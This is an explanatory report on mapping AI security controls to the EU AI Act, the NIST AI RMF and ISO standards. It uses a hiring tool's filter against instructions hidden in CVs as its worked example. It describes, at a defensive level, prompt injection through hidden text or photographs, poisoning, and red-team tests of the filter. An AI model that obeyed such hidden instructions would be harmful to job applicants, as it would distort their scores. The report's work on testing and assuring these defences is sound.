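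Coverage also depends on the direction of the mapping. The Art of Service gives 82% coverage in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* but only 16% in *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The difference can be legitimate, since the vendor counted 38 controls in the ISO standard and 300 in NIST's catalogue, and a long list can cover most of a short one without the reverse being true. Quoting only the 82% would be misleading.

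Set relations work best for similar documents, such as two versions of a standard. The report's "supportive" style is usually more informative for mapping a technical control to a legal duty. A control supports a requirement if it helps achieve all or part of it, and the mapper can add one of three properties. The control is an "example of" a way to meet the requirement if other ways exist, and "integral to" the requirement if it can't be met without the control. The control "precedes" the requirement if it has to be in place first.

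### Why links do not always carry over

Companies often combine mappings. If one table links a control to a NIST outcome and another links that outcome to an article of the AI Act, it is tempting to link the control directly to the article. This can fail when the links are intersections. Suppose three documents contain these requirements:

- A: remove hidden text from CVs, and record each removal.
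- B: record each removal, and keep the records for six months.
- C: keep the records for six months, and let applicants see them.

A intersects with B, and B intersects with C, but A and C have nothing in common. Someone who chained the two links would wrongly conclude that removing hidden text helps applicants see their records.

Equal and subset relations carry over through a chain of mappings. If everything in A is in B, and everything in B is in C, then everything in A is in C. Large overlaps carry over only in part. If each document has ten requirements and shares eight with the next, A and C must share at least 8 + 8 − 10 = 6. Each further link lowers this minimum by two, so after five links the first and last documents may share nothing.

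Supportive links need the same caution. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. In software security, for example, some tools work out which attack techniques apply to a known vulnerability by going through two intermediate catalogues, one of weaknesses and one of attack patterns. According to *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), these tools inherit the noise in the tables that connect the catalogues.

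Many vendors map laws and frameworks to a common list of controls instead of to each other. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* connects more than 260 laws and frameworks to one list, and the vendor writes that a single control can "simultaneously satisfy" requirements across dozens of them. But two unrelated requirements can both be subsets of the same broad control.

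Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) applies the five relations to the Act. It marks Article 15(1) as equal to a control called AAT-20, under which "measures exist" to ensure that AI systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently, and have competent human oversight. It also marks Article 14(1), on human oversight, as a subset of AAT-20. Together, these relations imply that Article 14(1) is a subset of Article 15(1), which doesn't mention human oversight. Article 15(1) should have been marked as a subset of AAT-20, because the control covers more than the paragraph does.

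Correcting that row would leave a larger problem. The table also marks Article 15(5) as a subset of AAT-20, with the maximum strength of 10. AAT-20 does not mention attacks, let alone the five kinds of measure against them in Article 15(5). A company could adopt AAT-20 with a short policy on secure development, and the table would suggest that it had fully covered Article 15(5).

### How researchers have mapped the AI Act

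Early academic work started with the Act's text. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) looked for duties that mention safety, cybersecurity, robustness or related terms such as risk, incident and misuse. They found 23 and counted 15 that apply to providers of high-risk systems, although their table shows only 14.

They paraphrased each duty to make the list readable and advised readers to consult the original text too. That advice matters for Article 15(5), which they shortened to establishing "cybersecurity measures against adversarial and poisoning attacks". The paraphrase leaves out "unauthorised third parties", the five verbs and "where appropriate", the parts of the paragraph lawyers are most likely to argue about. A mapping based on the paraphrase would look more certain than the law is.

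*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, from December 2025, also links requirements to ways of checking them. It groups the Act's duties under 11 headings. Seven come from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the others are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. It divides each heading into smaller requirements and searches standards, audit manuals and research papers for suitable checks.

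They also gave every check two labels. The first marks it as either a control, such as a review of procedures, or a test of how the system behaves. The second identifies its target as the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. These labels help readers notice when a claim about a product is based only on a check of the organisation's processes.

The mapping's coverage of attacks is thin, however. It lists four checks for general resilience, including deliberately causing faults in a realistic environment and looking for backup components, but only red-teaming for "robustness to attacks". The researchers describe the mapping as a reusable reference, not an exhaustive list, so a provider could add checks on input filters, permission limits and monitoring.

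### A table that grades its links

Mappers can make a compliance table more accurate by grading how fully each control meets a requirement. Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, compares 31 items from the Act with the AI Adoption Controls Framework, a set of controls for organisations that use AI. At the framework's Level 3, controls meet 17 items directly and 13 in part. Saxton deliberately left the remaining item out of scope.

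The notes on partial links are the most useful part because they show an employer what to add, which a simple tick would not. For example, Article 25 covers three situations in which an employer becomes a provider. Saxton's controls would catch all three because they have the organisation recheck its role whenever a system, its purpose or its branding changes. But they omit the written agreements with component suppliers that Article 25(4) requires.

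Saxton also rates confidence in each mapping, 26 as high and five as medium. The Article 25 mapping is rated high even though the link is partial, because Saxton is confident that the coverage is incomplete. Readers could mistake "high" for a rating of how well the controls work.

Even a direct link is only a comparison of two texts. Article 26(2) requires competent, trained people to oversee a high-risk system, and Saxton links it directly to a control that requires trained reviewers with the authority to stop the system. The link doesn't show that any particular employer has trained its recruiters. Saxton drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day, apparently without an outside reviewer.

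### One input filter and six provisions

Suppose the hiring tool's provider has installed an input filter that removes any text a recruiter could not see and records what it removed. The table below maps this filter to six provisions, using the supportive relations from IR 8477.

| Provision | Relation | Evidence needed | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5), resilience to attacks | Example of: the filter helps prevent and detect one kind of attack | Tests of the whole tool by attackers who know how the filter works, and the filter's false-alarm rate | Visible instructions, poisoning, confidentiality attacks, and the response after a detection |
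| Article 9, risk management | Example of: the filter is one possible measure under paragraph 5 | A risk assessment that includes hidden text, thresholds set before testing, and reasons for accepting the residual risk | Other risks, such as bias, and the rest of the procedure |
| MEASURE 2.7, evaluation of security | None for the filter itself, but a report on its tests is an example of an evaluation | A documented evaluation, even if the results are poor | The security of other components, and any duty to fix what the tests find |
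| MANAGE 4.1, monitoring after deployment | Example of, if staff use the filter's records | The monitoring plan, and notes of what staff did about flagged CVs | User feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning |
| Clause 8.1, operational control | Example of, if the company has set a criterion that the filter enforces | The written criterion, and logs showing that the filter ran on every CV | Other processes, suppliers, and whether the criterion is strict enough |
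| Control A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Example of, if the company's monitoring includes the filter's records | A definition of the monitoring tasks, and records of the reviews | Repairs, updates, support, and attacks that the filter misses |

The filter is not integral to any of the six provisions, because the provider could meet them without it, for instance by extracting all text from page images and monitoring the scores. The filter also does not satisfy any of them by itself. A mapper limited to set relations would probably write "intersects with" in most rows, which is true but hides the differences between them.

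A simple tick would mislead most in the row for MEASURE 2.7, because a report showing that many attacks got past the filter would be good evidence for that measure but evidence against compliance with Article 15(5).

Three of the links depend on what people do with the filter. If nobody reads its records, it still removes hidden text but contributes little to MANAGE 4.1 or A.6.2.6. The link to clause 8.1 exists only because the company has decided that the model may receive nothing but visible text. The row would be wrong for a company that installed the same software without setting any criterion.

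Microsoft's crosswalk would help with only part of this work. It sensibly links MANAGE 4.1 to the guidance on A.6.2.6, but it links no subcategory to clause 8.1, so the provider would have to find that connection by reading the standard.

### Recurring errors

The worked example avoids several errors common in published mappings. One is treating evidence about an organisation as evidence about a product, as when a vendor cites its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the row for Article 15(5) instead of in a row about procedures.

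A similar error is to confuse a model with the system built on it. The supplier of a language model may publish excellent results against prompt injection, and the hiring tool's provider may copy them into its table. Those tests did not cover text extraction, so the provider can cite the figures as a reason for choosing the model but needs its own results for the tool.

Mappings can also make voluntary guidance look equivalent to a legal duty. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that tables of clauses, functions and articles imply that the three instruments are largely interchangeable. The instruments differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they treat risk. For instance, a row that equated accepting a risk under the NIST framework with accepting one under Article 9 would hide that an authority can overrule the Article 9 decision.

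It is also easy to confuse the provider's duties with the deployer's. An employer that completed every Article 26 row in Saxton's table would have organised its own use of the tool well but shown nothing about compliance with Article 15, which binds the provider. The provider's table cannot show that the employer gave its recruiters time to check flagged CVs. A column naming the company responsible for each requirement would prevent most of these mistakes.

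The most common error is probably to treat the existence of a control as proof that it works. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which maps its controls to 17 external frameworks, warns that "a control being present is not evidence that it is effective". The wording of many control lists encourages this error. Most entries in the Secure Controls Framework begin with "Mechanisms exist to", so a company could truthfully tick the row for a filter that misses most attacks, or one that staff have switched off.

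### What mappings are good for

Mappings can still save work. According to Dhiman, companies often treat the three instruments as separate projects, each with its own list of AI systems, risk register and monitoring reports. In the worked example, one report on the filter's tests is relevant to Article 15(5), Article 9 and MEASURE 2.7, and one set of logs is relevant to the other three provisions. The provider can reuse this evidence as long as it applies a different standard in each row.

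Mappings also give people with different training a shared vocabulary. A lawyer who reads "respond to" in Article 15(5) and an engineer who maintains the filter may not realise they are discussing the same procedure for flagged CVs. To complete a row together, they have to agree on what happens after a detection and who is responsible.

A good mapping also shows gaps. The last column of the worked example shows that the filter cannot defend against visible instructions, so the provider still needs a defence that can. Scarfone and colleagues add that mapping can reveal ambiguous wording and duplication in the source documents. They recommend passing on these findings, which can improve the next edition.

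It is harder to say how much work a mapping saves. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) combines the same three instruments into a single set of controls for transport systems. It estimates what separate compliance programmes would produce, but acknowledges that a real programme might produce something different. It also does not measure the effort needed to keep the mapping up to date.

That effort could be substantial because the documents keep changing. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act in 2026, so any table that still cites the defence in the original Act is out of date. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and the European cybersecurity standard is still a draft. A mapping should therefore give the edition of each document and the date it was last checked.

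### How far mappers agree

The few studies available suggest that mapping requires judgment and that independent experts would often produce noticeably different tables. Most of these studies are small or measure something slightly different from agreement between mappings.

*AspisAI* (2026), a framework for automated compliance monitoring, compares seven mappings with NIST's official references. Four (57%) matched exactly. The other three pointed to different controls in the same ISO family, which the researcher does not consider genuine errors. With only seven mappings, the true rate of exact matches could be from about 18% to 90%.

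In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), assessors rated security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60.0% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much weight the calculation gives to small differences.

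These assessors rated controls instead of linking clauses, but some of them disagreed for a reason that also matters for mappings. A company's documents might describe a security scan without showing that the software enforces it. One assessor might give credit for the document, while another would want proof of enforcement. The same could happen with the hiring tool if its manual described the filter but nobody could produce logs of its use.

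Other projects have yet to measure agreement. In *AppSec Core* (2026), one curator created and reviewed all the mappings between security frameworks. The project compared 138 pairs with references published by NIST and found much more agreement than in randomly shuffled pairs. This shows that the links aren't arbitrary, but doing better than chance is a low standard for evidence in a compliance file. Earlier preprints reported agreement of 97% to 100% in other comparisons. The 2026 paper no longer relies on those figures and calls an independent review the most important next step.

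UGAF-ITS also uses a crosswalk coded without an independent check. In a planned check, two practitioners will code 30 obligations separately, with a target kappa of at least 0.70. If they disagree too much, the crosswalk will need revision. The coverage figure counts how many obligations have a link but doesn't measure whether the links are good.

AI models can produce mappings quickly, but quick mappings are not necessarily correct. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used five models to score how similar pairs of policy documents were on 15 topics, then compared the models' scores with each other and, for two pairs, with human annotators' scores. It reports that the models and the people used the scale differently, which it calls a calibration gap. A company should therefore not treat a model's similarity score of 80% as 80% compliance.

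Published tables can differ even more. The Art of Service found only one link for the AI RMF's 72 subcategories in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a comparison with an ISO guide to AI risk management. For the same two documents, INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* links the whole GOVERN function to clauses on leadership, integration, design and evaluation. Much of the difference probably comes from the level of detail, because INCITS compared whole functions and The Art of Service counted individual subcategories. A buyer who saw only one table could not know this.

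Nobody seems to have published a study in which several independent mappers linked the same runtime control to Article 15(5) and the NIST and ISO provisions. Until someone does, a company can follow Scarfone and colleagues' advice and have other experts review a sample of its mapping before completing it. It should also record the reason for every link, so that a reviewer who disagrees can see why the mapper chose it.

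### From a table to an assurance case

An assurance case is a stronger way to support an important claim. It states the claim, explains why certain evidence would support it, and provides that evidence. For the hiring tool, a short version could look like this:

- Claim: fewer than 2% of attempts to change a score with text that recruiters cannot see will succeed.
- Context: the claim applies to the current version of the tool, to CVs in PDF format, and to applicants who know how the filter works.
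- Argument: hidden text can change a score only if it reaches the model. Extracted text is the only route to the model, and the filter removes whatever is missing from the image of the page.
- Evidence: a review of the software confirms that no other route exists. In 149 independent attacks by testers who knew the filter, none succeeded. Logs show that the filter ran on every CV.
- Counterclaim: an applicant may find a hiding place that the testers missed, or an update to the language model may change how the tool behaves.

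Anyone who doubts the claim can see which part to challenge. An engineer might point out that the tool also reads each CV's file name, which would disprove the argument that extracted text is the only route. A statistician might object that 149 attacks support the 2% limit only if they resemble what real applicants would try. Neither could object so specifically to a table that only linked "input filter" to "Article 15(5)".

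Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues used this approach in 2024 for attacks that rely on unusual characters. They start with Article 15(5) and propose a simple filter for those characters, then a filter that engineers refine through testing, and finally retraining the model, which is more robust but costs more. They present the argument, including counterclaims, in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing such arguments.

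*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several layers of defence. In the hiring system, these would be the upload portal, the input filter, the model, the check on its output, and the recruiter who uses the score. Staff in a further layer above these track incidents, evaluate the defences and report to others.

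Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, so they judge a case partly by how well it deals with them. Suppose a recruiter finds an instruction hidden in an applicant's photograph. The provider would add this to the case as a counterclaim, then either limit the claim to CVs without photographs or improve the filter and repeat the tests. An ordinary mapping would probably still have a tick beside Article 15(5).

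Assurance cases also have drawbacks. In the 2024 papers, people wrote the arguments by hand, so updating them often takes a lot of work, and the papers offered worked examples instead of experimental results. A provider can also write a persuasive case that leaves out its worst test results. An assurance case does not create a presumption of conformity, so an authority can still reach a different conclusion.

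A small company would struggle to write an assurance case for every row of a long table. It should probably start with the claims that would harm applicants most if they proved false, such as the one about hidden text. The row for Article 15(5) can then cite the assurance case, so readers can check the test results behind it.
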